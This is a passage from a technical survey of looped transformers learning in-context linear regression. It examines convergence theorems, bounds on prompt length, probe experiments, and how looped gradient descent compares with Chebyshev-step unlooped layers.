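Gatmiry and colleagues also trained such models, mostly on ten-dimensional problems with $\Sigma^* = I$. The loss fell quickly, and models with more loops reached lower values. One layer looped $L$ times did about as well as $L$ separate layers, with only a fraction of the weights. They report that $A$ converged to the identity for every loop count they tried except one, and that convergence took longer with more loops, as the theory predicts.

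The model with a single loop was the exception, and the formula for one layer may explain why. With $\Sigma^* = I$, the best single step has $A = \frac{n}{n+d+1}I$, which is $0.65\,I$ for 20 examples in ten dimensions. Successful training would therefore not bring $A$ close to the identity unless the prompts were very long.

Gatmiry and colleagues report that in five dimensions, $A$ came very close to the identity even when prompts had fewer examples than dimensions. This result is harder to accept as stated, because the loss has its minimum elsewhere. For five examples, five dimensions and two loops, the best multiple of the identity is about $0.42\,I$, and $A = I$ would give more than six times the error of always predicting zero. The learned matrix probably had the form of the identity, with equal diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, but a smaller scale.

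In the most informative test, Gatmiry and colleagues took models trained with two or five loops and applied the same layer many more times than in training. The models kept improving, even on prompts whose inputs had a different covariance, though the errors there were larger. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a good iterative algorithm and not just a computation that works for a fixed number of passes.

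With these restricted weights, any small enough positive definite $A$ gives a loop that improves with further passes. The test therefore shows that training chose a stable step, which is a weaker result than discovering the iteration itself. It is still a real finding, because the training loss measured the error only after two or five loops. The average error cannot keep falling forever, because with enough loops the occasional prompt on which the loop diverges will dominate the average. When prompts are long compared with the dimension, these cases are too rare to show up in a test.

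### What the theorem takes for granted

Several features of the result come from the set-up and not from training:

- The attention is linear, and there are no feed-forward layers.
- Most blocks of $P$ and $Q$ start at the right values and cannot move. In the convergence theorem $u$ is also fixed, so training only has to find $A$.
- All loops share their weights by design. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether training converges when each layer has its own.
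- The inputs are Gaussian, the labels are exactly linear and contain no noise, and the covariance of the hidden weights matches that of the inputs.
- Training follows gradient flow on the population loss, as if it saw every possible prompt at once and took infinitely small steps.

The theorem also needs extremely long prompts. For $d = 10$ and $L = 5$, the left side of its condition is $4000/\sqrt n$ and the right side is $1/1024$. This requires

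$$n \ge (4000 \times 1024)^2 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13}$$

examples in every prompt, and each extra loop raises the number more than sixteenfold. The experiments used prompts incomparably shorter than this, some with fewer examples than dimensions.

The guarantee is weak even with 17 trillion examples in a prompt, where the bound on the optimal loss is 1, compared with 10 for always predicting zero. The constant $c$ equals 4, so the theorem only places $A$ between $-3$ and $5$ times the inverse covariance. The lower limit does not become positive until prompts have about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ examples. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the theorem for what happens at realistic prompt lengths, and Gatmiry and colleagues list a proof for short prompts as an open problem.

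### Can hand-set weights avoid the exponential requirement?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency*, set out to remove this requirement. They choose the weights of a linear looped model by hand and prove that its relative error after $T$ loops is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{T}{2\kappa}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number of the inputs in the prompt. A number of examples proportional to the dimension is enough to keep $\kappa$ moderate. In four dimensions, they measured an average $\kappa$ of 4.57 with 16 examples and 1.62 with 128. At those values, the bound guarantees an error below 1% after 43 and 15 loops respectively.

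Their task is a variant of regression in which the prompt gives a number $\alpha$ and the model has to produce a vector whose inner product with the hidden weights equals $\alpha$. The loop stores a multiple of the current weight estimate in the last row of its hidden state and improves it by one gradient step per pass.

This result is about what the model can represent, and Chen and colleagues do not analyze what training would find. They therefore avoid the earlier theorem's need for exponentially many examples, which comes from estimating the loss of a *learned* matrix averaged over all prompts. Their experiment runs gradient descent directly on synthetic data and contains no trained transformer.

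Their bound also relies on a step size of $1/\lambda_{\max}(XX^\top)$, which depends on the prompt. A network with fixed weights would need to compute this number first.

### A better bound for the trained loop

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, raise a more damaging objection. The convergence result of Gatmiry and colleagues guarantees a final loss of order

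$$\frac{d^{5/2}L\,4^L}{\sqrt n},$$

while one layer that takes a single gradient step achieves a loss of order $d^2/n$. The single step has the better guarantee for every choice of $n$, $d$ and $L$. With $\Sigma^* = I$, its exact loss is $d(d+1)/(n+d+1)$. At the 17 trillion examples needed for ten dimensions and five loops, this is less than $10^{-11}$, whereas the bound for the optimal looped model is 1. Gatmiry and colleagues had shown that training finds a multi-step procedure, but not that the extra steps were of any use.

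The upper bound is weak because of how it is proved, not because the looped model performs badly. In the experiments, more loops gave a lower loss. Expanding $(I - \hat\Sigma)^{2L}$ produces large terms with alternating signs, which nearly cancel when $\hat\Sigma$ is close to the identity. Gatmiry and colleagues bound the error of each term separately and add the bounds, which loses the cancellation and introduces a factor that grows exponentially with $L$.

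Huang and colleagues avoid the loss by treating $\hat\Sigma - I$ as a single small quantity. Standard results on random matrices show that its size is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ and that large deviations are very unlikely. With this estimate, they prove that gradient flow on the same restricted model can bring the loss down to order

$$\left(\frac{L^2 d \log^2 d}{n}\right)^L.$$

Now $L$ is an exponent on a number that is small for long enough prompts, so extra loops reduce the loss. About $\log d$ loops are enough to make the loss smaller than any chosen power of $1/d$, provided that $n$ exceeds $d$ by some logarithmic factors. For $d = 10$ and $L = 5$, the expression in brackets falls below 1 at about 1,300 examples. This figure is rough because the theorem's constants are unspecified, but the number of examples required no longer grows exponentially with the number of loops.

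The improvement makes the theoretical result relevant to prompts that one could actually build. Huang and colleagues keep most of the other assumptions, including linear attention, Gaussian data and the population loss, and they still train only $A$. Their repaired theorem shows that training can find a preconditioner good enough for repeated steps to beat a single one.

### Training on the intermediate steps

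The main result of Huang and colleagues is about a model that writes out each step instead of looping over a hidden state, much as language models generate intermediate results before the final answer in chain-of-thought reasoning. The model has to output the hidden vector $w^*$ itself. The prompt ends with an extra token that holds an initial guess $w_0 = 0$. One layer of linear attention processes the prompt and produces a token containing $w_1$. This token is added to the prompt, and the same layer runs again to produce $w_2$, and so on.

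At each step, the score between the latest token and example $i$ is the current error on that example, $x_i^\top w_t - y_i$. The layer multiplies each input $x_i$ by its score and by $-\eta/n$. The sum over all examples is one gradient step, which the layer adds to $w_t$. The weight vector is therefore visible in the output at every stage, whereas the looped model holds only the errors and the current prediction.

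Without intermediate tokens, such a layer can again do no better than one gradient step. With about $\log d$ tokens, its error can fall below any chosen power of $1/d$, even when the prompt is only slightly longer than the dimension $d$. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient flow finds suitable weights from a favourable starting point. Their proof covers training two matrices at once, while the theorems for looped transformers cover training only $A$.

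The training signal makes this easier. Huang and colleagues run gradient descent on each training prompt and put the correct vectors $w_1, \dots, w_k$ into the sequence. At every position, the model sees the correct current vector and learns to produce the next one, with $w^*$ as the last target. The looped model has no such intermediate targets, since its loss depends only on the final prediction. A model's success at copying the steps of gradient descent is little evidence about whether a network would learn gradient descent without being shown its steps. The looped result bears more directly on that question, although the restricted weights already supply the form of the step.

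Huang and colleagues prove that small errors do not build up when the trained model continues from its own outputs, because each gradient step also shrinks the errors left by earlier ones. The guarantee also covers runs with more steps than in training, and inputs with a different covariance if its eigenvalues lie safely between 0 and $2/\eta$.

Their experiment relaxes an important assumption by starting both full weight matrices from random values. They trained for 750 iterations in ten dimensions, with 20 examples and $\eta = 0.4$. The blocks that the theory sets to zero went to zero during training, and the remaining ones took the predicted form, up to a scale factor. The final error was close to zero with ten written steps and fell further with more steps, up to 40. The best single step on these prompts leaves about 35% of the error from always predicting zero. For this model, training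 found both the structure and the size of the gradient step, but it had the correct steps to learn from.

Other work trains a single pass and adds the loop only afterwards. The experiments in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* do this to find the direction of greatest variation in data. With 16 dimensions and 32 data points, the error fell exponentially over up to 25 loops, and layers with more training came closer to the speed of the true power method. Since that method repeats the same operation on each pass, a layer that has learned one pass well can be useful in a loop even if it wasn't trained in one.

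*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) applies the same approach to softmax attention. Each prompt contains examples from two classes, and the model has to find a vector that separates them. Zhang and Cao train one layer to imitate a single step of ordinary gradient descent and then loop it. The trained layer performs a slightly different step, in which the gradient is divided by the current loss.

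The softmax explains the difference. The loss in this task is a sum of exponentials, one for each example, and its gradient weights every example by its exponential. Softmax attention computes the same exponentials but divides them by their sum, which is the loss. Zhang and Cao prove that training has a unique best solution of this kind and converges to it. They also give conditions under which the looped model predicts accurately on prompts from other distributions. As with the nonlinear labels in section 2, the architecture partly determined which algorithm the layer learned, even though the teacher here used a different one.

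## What do standard looped transformers learn when trained on regression?

The proofs in section 3 cover linear attention with most of the weights fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues (2023, published at ICLR 2024) instead trained every weight of a standard block with softmax attention and a feed-forward network. Their looped model came close to the accuracy of least squares, and its predictions improved from loop to loop until they settled. This is still the main experiment on what an unrestricted looped model learns from regression.

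Some findings about restricted models may not hold when all the weights can change. In preliminary checks, for example, Ott no longer found the rotation described in section 3 after removing the restrictions on the linear model's weights.

### The model and its update

The block is a single GPT-2 layer with eight attention heads and 256 numbers per token. The prompts are the same as in section 1, with 20 dimensions and 40 examples. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so one run gives a prediction before the first example and another after each example. The training loss includes all 41 predictions.

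Let $P$ be the prompt as a matrix of token vectors and $Y_t$ the hidden state after $t$ loops. The model starts from $Y_0 = 0$ and repeats

$$Y_{t+1} = M(Y_t + P),$$

where $M$ is the block. Adding $P$ again at every loop is called input injection. Without it, the prompt is only the starting state and the update is $Y_{t+1} = M(Y_t)$. As section 1 mentioned, that version breaks down soon after the trained number of loops.

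The reason lies in the fixed points, the hidden states that another loop leaves unchanged. Without injection, the weights alone determine the fixed points, and the prompt can only influence which one the loop reaches. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves that such networks have only countably many fixed points and that their outcome cannot depend strongly on the input. The correct answers to regression prompts, however, form a continuum. With injection, a fixed point must satisfy $Y = M(Y + P)$, an equation that differs for every prompt. Labovich proves that injection combined with normalization reliably allows fixed points that attract nearby states and vary smoothly with the input.

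The linear loop in section 2 works without injection because its hand-set weights copy the inputs unchanged through every pass. A trained block isn't guaranteed to do this. If each pass weakened the stored inputs by 5%, less than a tenth of their original size would remain after 50 passes.

Looped models still differ in whether they use injection. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses the same additive injection. *Looped Transformers as Optimizers* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among looped language models, Huginn has injection and Ouro does not. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that injection and normalization make the hidden states of such models converge.

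### Scoring a window of loops

Gatmiry and colleagues scored only the prediction after the last loop. Yang and colleagues score the last $T$ loops of a run of $b$ loops:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=b-T+1}^{b}\big(\hat{y}^{(t)} - y\big)^2,$$

where $\hat{y}^{(t)}$ is the prediction after $t$ loops and $y$ is the correct output. Training averages this over prompts and over the number of examples seen. For linear regression they chose $b = 20$ and $T = 15$, so the loss covers loops 6 to 20. A shorter window saves memory.

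They chose these values after trying $b$ from 12 to 50 and windows $T$ of 5, 10 and 15 loops. With $b = 12$, the looped model performs as many layer passes as the 12-layer unlooped model, but it was less accurate and its predictions diverged beyond the trained loops. With $b = 20$, the predictions still diverged in later loops when $T = 10$, but were stable when $T = 15$. Larger values of $b$ were also stable, but training took longer and the predictions eventually took more loops to settle. With $T = 20$, training was unstable unless they added measures such as gradient clipping.

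A short run probably fails because the loss cannot distinguish a prediction that has settled from one that is only passing close to the right answer. Suppose that a small error in the hidden state grows by 5% per loop. Over 15 loops it doubles, which may hardly affect the loss. Over 100 loops it grows about 130-fold. In the linear loop a small enough step size rules out such growth, but here only the loss discourages it, and only as far as loop $b$. (Section 7 covers later tests of running loops longer.)

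### Accuracy, depth and training data

With these settings, the looped model nearly matched least squares and equalled the much larger 12-layer unlooped model. But Yang and colleagues found that one layer had to run roughly 20 times to reach the error of an 8-layer unlooped model, which is about 2.5 times as many layer passes.

If both models took the same gradient step in every pass, eight loops would have been enough. The researchers conclude that the two models learn different representations. One possible reason is that separate layers can take steps of different sizes, and a well-chosen sequence of step sizes converges faster than repeating the same step size.

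Blocks of several layers converged in fewer loops. Widening the tokens beyond 256 numbers brought no further gain. Eight attention heads worked better than two or 32, since GPT-2 divides a fixed width among its heads, leaving each of 32 heads only eight numbers.

The looped model also needed fewer distinct training prompts than the unlooped model. In most experiments, new prompts are generated throughout training, but for this test Yang and colleagues reused a fixed pool. The looped model learned the task from a smaller pool in 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, which they attribute to its having fewer parameters.

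### Sparse weights, trees and neural networks

Yang and colleagues trained separate models on three other kinds of function, with the best $b$ and $T$ for each:

| Hidden function | $b$ | $T$ | Looped compared with unlooped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 20 weights | 20 | 15 | About equal |
| Linear, only 3 of 20 weights nonzero | 20 | 10 | Better |
| Decision tree of depth 4 | 70 | 15 | About equal |
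| Two-layer neural network, 100 hidden units | 12 | 5 | About equal |

They suggest using the required $b$ and $T$ to measure how difficult a task is for a transformer. The neural network task fits this idea badly, because the network has about 2,100 parameters but needed the fewest loops. They don't explain why. A small $b$ might only mean that the model settles early on a less exact answer.

On the sparse problem, the looped model did better than the unlooped one at every level of sparsity they tried, or at least as well. Yang and colleagues also compare it with the Lasso, a form of least squares that penalises the absolute size of the weights and so favours solutions with many zeros. The errors with 40 examples were:

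| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Least squares | $8.2 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Lasso | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Looped transformer | $6.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Unlooped transformer | $1.7 \times 10^{-3}$ |

The looped model's error is about a third of the unlooped model's but more than four times the Lasso's. Yang and colleagues' claim that it outperforms the Lasso refers to prompts with fewer than 10 examples. Even there the comparison favours the transformer, because they used a Lasso penalty of 0.01 for prompts of every length, and adjusting the penalty to the length would have made the Lasso more accurate. Under the usual definition, a penalty of 0.01 shrinks each nonzero weight by about 0.01, which by itself explains a squared error near $10^{-4}$.

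They conjecture that looping favours simpler, sparser solutions. But both transformers were trained on sparse prompts, so both could learn from the data that most weights are zero, and only the difference between them needs further explanation. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024) proves that transformers can implement a learned version of an iterative algorithm for sparse problems, which suggests a more specific possible explanation.

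The test on real data is weak. Yang and colleagues took ten data sets with yes-or-no labels from the OpenML collection, trained on nine at a time and tested on the tenth. The looped model was more accurate than the unlooped model on six data sets, less accurate on three and equally accurate on one. But its average accuracy was only 56%, against 54% for the unlooped model, and both models did worse than random guessing on three data sets.

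Much larger looped models have since worked on real tabular data. In the closest follow-up, *LoopICL*, Balef and Eggensperger (2026) trained a single looped block for half a million steps on synthetic classification tasks. On two benchmarks of real data, the model was competitive with TabICLv2, a leading unlooped model, with 88% fewer parameters. It worked best at around 12 loops, although training had used at most eight. This supports the claim that one shared block can replace a deep stack in in-context learning. It does not test what the block computes in regression, because the model only handles classification.

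### What the probes found

Besides measuring accuracy, Yang and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states. Each probe was a small neural network with 64 hidden units that took a weighted average of the token vectors and was trained to reconstruct a given quantity from it. They trained a separate probe for each layer or loop and each number of examples.

They probed for the least-squares solution and for $X^\top y$, which gives the direction of the first gradient step from zero. Each example is a row of $X$ in their notation; in the notation of section 1, this vector is $Xy$.

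In the unlooped model, the probes recovered both quantities best at around the tenth of 12 layers. In the looped model, recovery improved with every loop. As a control, Yang and colleagues trained probes on prompts in which every hidden weight was 1 and tested them on prompts with random weights. Those probes had no chance to learn how to read the weights from the hidden state, and they did much worse, so the ordinary probes must have used information that the model had extracted from the examples.

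The result shows that the looped model refines its estimate, but it does not show that the model uses gradient descent, because any method that converges to the least-squares solution would make that solution easier to recover over time. The result for $X^\top y$ is even less specific to gradient descent. In plain gradient descent, the first estimate $w_1$ is proportional to this vector and later estimates move away from it, so one might expect it to be easiest to recover at the start. It could become easier to recover later simply because it resembles the solution, with which it has a correlation of about 0.8 in this set-up.

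### How much of the steady improvement comes from the loss?

The windowed loss favors models that improve early over models that produce their answer only at the end. For example, two hypothetical models, A and B, both start with a squared error of 1. A's error halves with every loop, while B's stays at 1 for 19 loops and falls to zero at loop 20. If training scores only the last loop, B is slightly better, because A still has an error of about one millionth. Averaged over loops 6 to 20, however, A has a loss of 0.002 and B has 0.93.

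Yang and colleagues raise $b$ gradually during training, so the window first covers loops 1 to 15 and then moves to later loops. This schedule made little difference except on decision trees, where it helped slightly.

The loss is lower the earlier the block gets the answer right, so a block that solved the problem in one loop and then held its answer would score best. The improvement is gradual because a single layer cannot solve the problem in one pass, so a more capable block might not improve gradually. In a small language-modelling run, *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) gave every loop the same target. The similarity between the first and last loops' outputs rose from 0.47 to 0.82 (where 1 means the same direction), and performance got worse.

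Other models have benefited from scoring intermediate loops. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) compares scoring the last loop, the last few loops and every loop, and favours scoring every loop. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), a model reached 99.93% accuracy on puzzles when all 16 iterations were scored and 99.72% when only the final one was. It also needed fewer calls per puzzle when all were scored.

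Without such scores, a model's early loops may not give usable predictions. In *ElTab*, Komisarczyk, Mathur and colleagues (2026) trained a six-loop classifier for tables with a loss on only the last loop. Stopping it after three loops lowered its ranking accuracy by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. When they added a small loss at one randomly chosen earlier loop in each training step, a single model worked well at every loop count, and its early hidden states became more like the final one. Balef and Eggensperger get a similar effect by scoring only the final loop but drawing the number of loops at random. In the version of their model whose updates don't depend on the planned number of loops, every loop up to the eighth is therefore sometimes scored as the final one.

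The learned procedure is therefore only partly "spontaneous". Unlike Huang, Wang and Lee in the chain-of-thought experiment in section 3, Yang and colleagues never showed their model the steps of gradient descent, so it had to learn what each update should do during training. But Yang and colleagues did choose the shared weights, the repeated prompt and the windowed loss, which all favour a procedure that approaches an answer and stays there.

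Looped models can also learn iterative procedures from a loss on the final answer alone. Zhang and Cao trained a 20-loop softmax model from scratch on classification prompts with 60 examples in 20 dimensions, comparing only its final vector with the correct one. The learned weight matrices had the structure that normalized gradient descent requires. *Inside the Loop* (2026) reports that looped models trained to follow chains of links, without feedback on intermediate steps, followed about one link per loop in most training runs if they had enough loops. It is still unknown whether a loss on the final answer alone is enough for the GPT-2-style block on regression, because the shortest window that Yang and colleagues tried was five loops.

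### Where the procedure stops working

If the trained block ran gradient descent exactly, its fixed point on noiseless prompts would be the least-squares solution. An unsuitable step size could make the loop slow or unstable, but it couldn't move the fixed point. Yang and colleagues report that their model's error stops falling well above zero, and that in the sparse task it ended up ten orders of magnitude above the least-squares error. The trained update must therefore differ from a gradient step at least near the solution, where the loop settles at a slightly wrong point.

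Yang and colleagues also tested the model on prompts unlike those in training, with mixed results. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the looped model matched or beat unlooped models with up to 20 layers. It also did well when all inputs lay in a 10-dimensional subspace, and when the examples and the query came from different regions of the input space.

The looped model behaved like a mildly regularised method on noisy labels. Least squares is most sensitive to noise when there are as many examples as dimensions, because some directions then have almost no data and the inverse magnifies the noise in them. The looped model had a smaller error peak at that point than the deeper unlooped models. Gradient descent would behave the same way if it were stopped early, because it barely moves in those directions, but a four-layer unlooped model also behaved this way.

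When Yang and colleagues tripled the size of the inputs, which makes no difference to least squares, the looped model did worse than the unlooped one. They conclude that the model only emulates an algorithm on the distribution it trained on, and has not found one that works on any input.

Linear attention has the same weakness because training fits its preconditioner to one covariance (see section 2). In a model trained on long prompts, tripling the inputs would make each layer multiply the error by −8. To fix this, *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) proposes rotating the covariance at random from prompt to prompt during training. The model then can't build one covariance into its weights and has to learn a more general form of gradient descent.

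Training with more iterations can have a similar effect. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, analyse a linear model that refines a weight estimate $k$ times, with $k$ even. In training, the inputs of each prompt have one of two variances, and the prompts are infinitely long. Let $m$ be the mean of the two variances and $h$ half their difference. After training, the fraction of the squared error that remains on a prompt with variance $\gamma$ is

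$$\left(\frac{(m-\gamma)^k - h^k}{m^k - h^k}\right)^2.$$

This is zero at both training variances for every $k$, so training error cannot be used to tell which $k$ is better, but it is not zero between them. If the training variances are 1 and 3, two iterations leave 11% of the error on a prompt with variance 2, four leave 0.4% and six leave 0.03%. As $k$ grows, the terms in $h$ become negligible and the formula approaches $(1 - \gamma/m)^{2k}$, the error of ordinary gradient descent with step size $1/m$.

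The model can fit the two training variances with a special-purpose calculation when it runs few iterations, but with many iterations the best solution is close to a general method. Xue and colleagues saw a similar pattern in looped transformers trained on a task that involves repeatedly looking up earlier symbols in a sequence. Accuracy on the training distribution levelled off near 100% at about two loops, while accuracy on a held-out type of sequence kept rising up to about 44 loops.

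## How many loops are needed, and does sharing weights make the result more reliable?

A loop that runs gradient descent with a fixed step size needs a number of passes proportional to the condition number κ. With separate weights, about √κ layers can be enough, because each layer can take a step of a different size. But this also lets the layers fit the training prompts in ways that fail badly on other prompts.

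Studying these questions requires a harder task than the one in section 3, where Gatmiry and colleagues drew all inputs from one distribution. With one distribution and long prompts, a single preconditioned step is enough, and *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* shows that extra depth brings no benefit. In *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) let the covariance change from prompt to prompt, with eigenvalues anywhere between 1 and κ. κ describes the whole collection of prompts because the same weights have to work for all of them. A prompt with covariance $I$ and one with covariance $100\,I$ are both easy on their own, but together they give κ = 100.

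### Why depth has to grow with κ

Most of the paper's results concern the restricted attention of section 3, in which a layer changes only the label row. Suppose layer $t$ takes a plain step of size $a_t$. In a direction where the prompt's covariance has eigenvalue $\lambda$, $L$ layers multiply the error by

$$p(\lambda) = (1 - a_1\lambda)(1 - a_2\lambda)\cdots(1 - a_L\lambda).$$

The polynomial $p$ has degree $L$ and equals 1 at $\lambda = 0$. For the model to work on every prompt, $p$ has to drop to nearly zero by $\lambda = 1$ and stay there until $\lambda = \kappa$, which a polynomial of low degree cannot do.

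Gatmiry and colleagues prove that other weights of the restricted form don't help. Multiplying all the example inputs and labels in a prompt by $\gamma$ multiplies the covariance by $\gamma^2$ but doesn't change the right answer. The model's prediction, however, is a polynomial in $\gamma^2$ of degree at most $L$, and it is zero at $\gamma = 0$. With fewer than about √κ layers, the prediction must therefore be wrong by a constant fraction on some prompt in the range. The argument also covers attention that applies a ReLU to its scores, setting negative ones to zero.

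The √κ here is only an order of magnitude. The proof needs $L \le \sqrt\kappa/6$, so at κ = 100 it rules out only single-layer models. A classical result on polynomials gives sharper bounds. At κ = 100, any restricted model with ten layers has an error of at least 26% on some prompt, and an error below 1% on every prompt requires at least 27 layers.

### One step size or many

The polynomials that achieve these limits are named after the 19th-century mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev. Gatmiry and colleagues build an unlooped transformer that uses them, in which each layer takes a gradient step of size $1/\theta_t$, where

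$$\theta_t = \frac{\kappa+1}{2} + \frac{\kappa-1}{2}\cos\frac{(2t-1)\pi}{2L}.$$

This procedure is called Chebyshev iteration. After $L$ layers the largest remaining error, as a fraction of the starting error, is about

$$2\left(\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}\right)^L.$$

A loop has to repeat one step size. The best choice is $2/(\kappa+1)$, which leaves up to $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ of the error after each pass. At κ = 100 that is 98%, compared with about 82% per layer for Chebyshev iteration. The following table gives the number of passes that brings the error below 1% for every eigenvalue between 1 and κ:

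| κ | Loop with the best single step | Layers with Chebyshev steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 19 | 8 |
| 100 | 231 | 27 |

The loop takes 231 passes, about half the 460 from section 1, which assumed a smaller step of $1/\kappa$. Chen and colleagues' bound from section 3 guarantees an error of at most 1% only after about 920 passes.

Chebyshev iteration is faster because it includes some steps so long that repeating them would make the error diverge. At κ = 100 with 27 layers, the step sizes range from 0.01 to 0.92. The longest step multiplies the error by about −91 on a prompt with covariance $100\,I$, and the other layers have to shrink it again. *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step* (Takabe and Wadayama, 2020) shows that the method's convergence rate is asymptotically optimal, even though it keeps no memory of earlier steps.

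*Gated KalmaNet* (2025) builds Chebyshev iteration by hand into a layer of a sequence model. In its tests on random regression problems, conjugate gradient, which adapts its steps to each problem, converged faster at first, but Chebyshev iteration caught up by the tenth iteration and eventually reached the smallest errors.

A compromise is to loop a block of several layers with different step sizes. At κ = 100 with Chebyshev steps, a two-layer block needs 59 loops (118 layer passes), while a five-layer block needs 11 loops (55 passes). This may partly explain why Yang and colleagues' larger blocks converged in fewer loops (section 4).

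### When layers can also change the inputs

Without the restriction, far fewer layers may be enough. Attention multiplies three copies of the hidden state, so if a layer can rewrite the inputs as well as the labels, the degree of the polynomial in $\gamma$ can triple with every layer. The 27 restricted layers at κ = 100 reach degree 54 in $\gamma$, while four unrestricted layers can reach $3^4 = 81$. Counting degrees therefore can't rule out a four-layer model, and Gatmiry and colleagues prove a lower bound of order log κ for this case. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* finds the same exponential growth in degree for looped and unlooped models on prompts with missing labels.

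A looped model can also match this bound. In a 2023 construction by Fu and colleagues, a loop with eight additional layers runs Newton's iteration, which needs about log κ loops (see section 6). So sharing weights does not change how the required depth grows with κ in the unrestricted case. In the restricted case, looped gradient descent needs about κ passes instead of √κ.

These results are about the best possible weights for regression. But in language modelling, *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that small models with separate layers beat looped ones, which share weights across layers, by about 0.10 nats of prediction loss at equal compute.

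### Training on two covariances

Separate weights can overfit. For example, suppose every training prompt has covariance $sI$, with $s$ equal to either 1 or 8, and the model makes two passes. Two separate layers can take steps of 1 and 1/8. The training error is then zero, because the layer with step 1 removes the error completely when $s = 1$, and the layer with step 1/8 does so when $s = 8$.

For a test prompt with $s = 4.5$, the same two layers multiply the error by

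$$(1 - 4.5)\left(1 - \tfrac{4.5}{8}\right) = -3.5 \times 0.4375 \approx -1.53.$$

The prediction is then further from the right answer than if the model had predicted zero.

A loop can't fit both training values exactly. With a step of 2/9, each pass multiplies the error by 7/9 when $s = 1$ and by −7/9 when $s = 8$, so after two passes about 60% remains in both cases. But at $s = 4.5$ a single pass removes the error completely. The table gives the factor by which each model multiplies the error in two passes:

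| Model | $s = 1$ | $s = 4.5$ | $s = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layers, steps 1 and 1/8 | 0 | −1.53 | 0 |
| Loop, step 2/9 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Separate layers, Chebyshev steps 0.49 and 0.14 | 0.43 | −0.43 | 0.43 |

A step size of 2/9 makes the two training errors equal. Training on the average squared error would give a slightly smaller step size, 3/17, which leaves 68%, 4% and 17% of the error at the three values of $s$.

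Separate step sizes are harmful here because the training data have a gap in the middle. The last row shows that if the training prompts covered the whole range from 1 to 8, two separate layers could do better than the loop in the worst case.

### How badly can separate layers fail?

The failure can get exponentially worse with depth. Gatmiry and colleagues prove this for κ of at least 10 by constructing a training distribution with $L$ different covariances, one for each layer. All the eigenvalues of the first $L-1$ covariances are between 1 and 2, and the last covariance is $\kappa I$. If each layer's preconditioner is the inverse of a different one of these covariances, then for every training prompt there is a layer that removes the error, so the training loss is zero.

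If a test prompt's eigenvalues all lie between 8 and κ, every layer except the last at least triples the error, because those layers have steps of at least 1/2. The squared error therefore grows like $9^{L-1}$, which is about 390 million for ten layers. If just one test prompt in 100 million has its eigenvalues between 8 and κ/2, the average squared error is about as large as that of a model that always predicts zero.

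This theorem shows that such a minimum exists, but it doesn't show that training reaches it. In the two-covariance example, a third layer could take a step of any size and the training error would still be zero. A step of 1 increases the error at $s = 4.5$ to 5.4 times its starting value, while a step of 2/9 reduces it to zero and keeps the error below half its starting value for every $s$ between 1 and 8. Since both steps give the same training loss, which one the model learns depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

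Results on training suggest that separate layers may avoid the worst solutions. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* shows that separate layers with equal initial step sizes keep them equal under gradient flow, if the covariance is randomly rotated from prompt to prompt and the labels contain no noise. The unlooped model then learns exactly what a looped one would. But the equal step sizes are unstable. If two layers start with slightly different step sizes, $a+e$ and $a-e$, together they multiply the error by $(1-as)^2 - e^2s^2$. A small difference $e$ lowers the loss, so training increases it, and random initial weights would normally make the step sizes differ from the start.

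In *Theoretical Interpretation of Learned Step Size in Deep-Unfolded Gradient Descent*, Takabe and Wadayama (2020) studied gradient descent with a separately trained size for each step. The learned sizes qualitatively matched Chebyshev steps. So, at least in their setting, training can lead separate layers to a solution that works across a range of eigenvalues.

### What makes the loop more robust

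For looped models, Gatmiry and colleagues prove a positive result, provided that in every direction some minimum share of the training prompts has a variance close to κ, the upper end of the range. If the step were much larger than $2/\kappa$, the loop would diverge on these prompts, and their errors would dominate the training loss. The best step is therefore small enough to keep the loop stable on prompts with smaller eigenvalues too, including prompts whose covariances never occurred in training.

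The training distribution that allowed separate layers to fail so badly meets this condition, because one prompt in $L$ has covariance $\kappa I$. So for the same data, every looped minimum within the theorem's range of preconditioners is safe given enough loops, while at least one unlooped minimum is not.

The guarantee covers eigenvalues up to slightly below κ, with a margin that shrinks as $L$ grows. Within that range, the bound on the loss is the larger of a chosen tolerance and a term that falls by a factor of about $1 - 1/\kappa$ per loop. (The theorem as printed gives the smaller of the two, but the proof supports only the larger.) At κ = 100, the bound becomes useful only after several hundred loops. The guarantee also doesn't extend to prompts with larger variances than in training. In the two-covariance example, a loop with step 2/9 diverges when $s$ exceeds 9.

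*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) proves a loosely similar guarantee for graph problems. Training determines a cutoff for graph difficulty, and the guarantee covers all test graphs below it.

Weight sharing alone does not make a model robust in this way. The restricted loop is robust because it can only run gradient descent, and a loop with slightly more freedom can overfit as separate layers do. The linear model that Xue and colleagues analyse (section 4) has an additional trainable factor $c$, which rescales the current weight estimate before the model compares its predictions with the labels. Setting $c = 1$ gives gradient descent.

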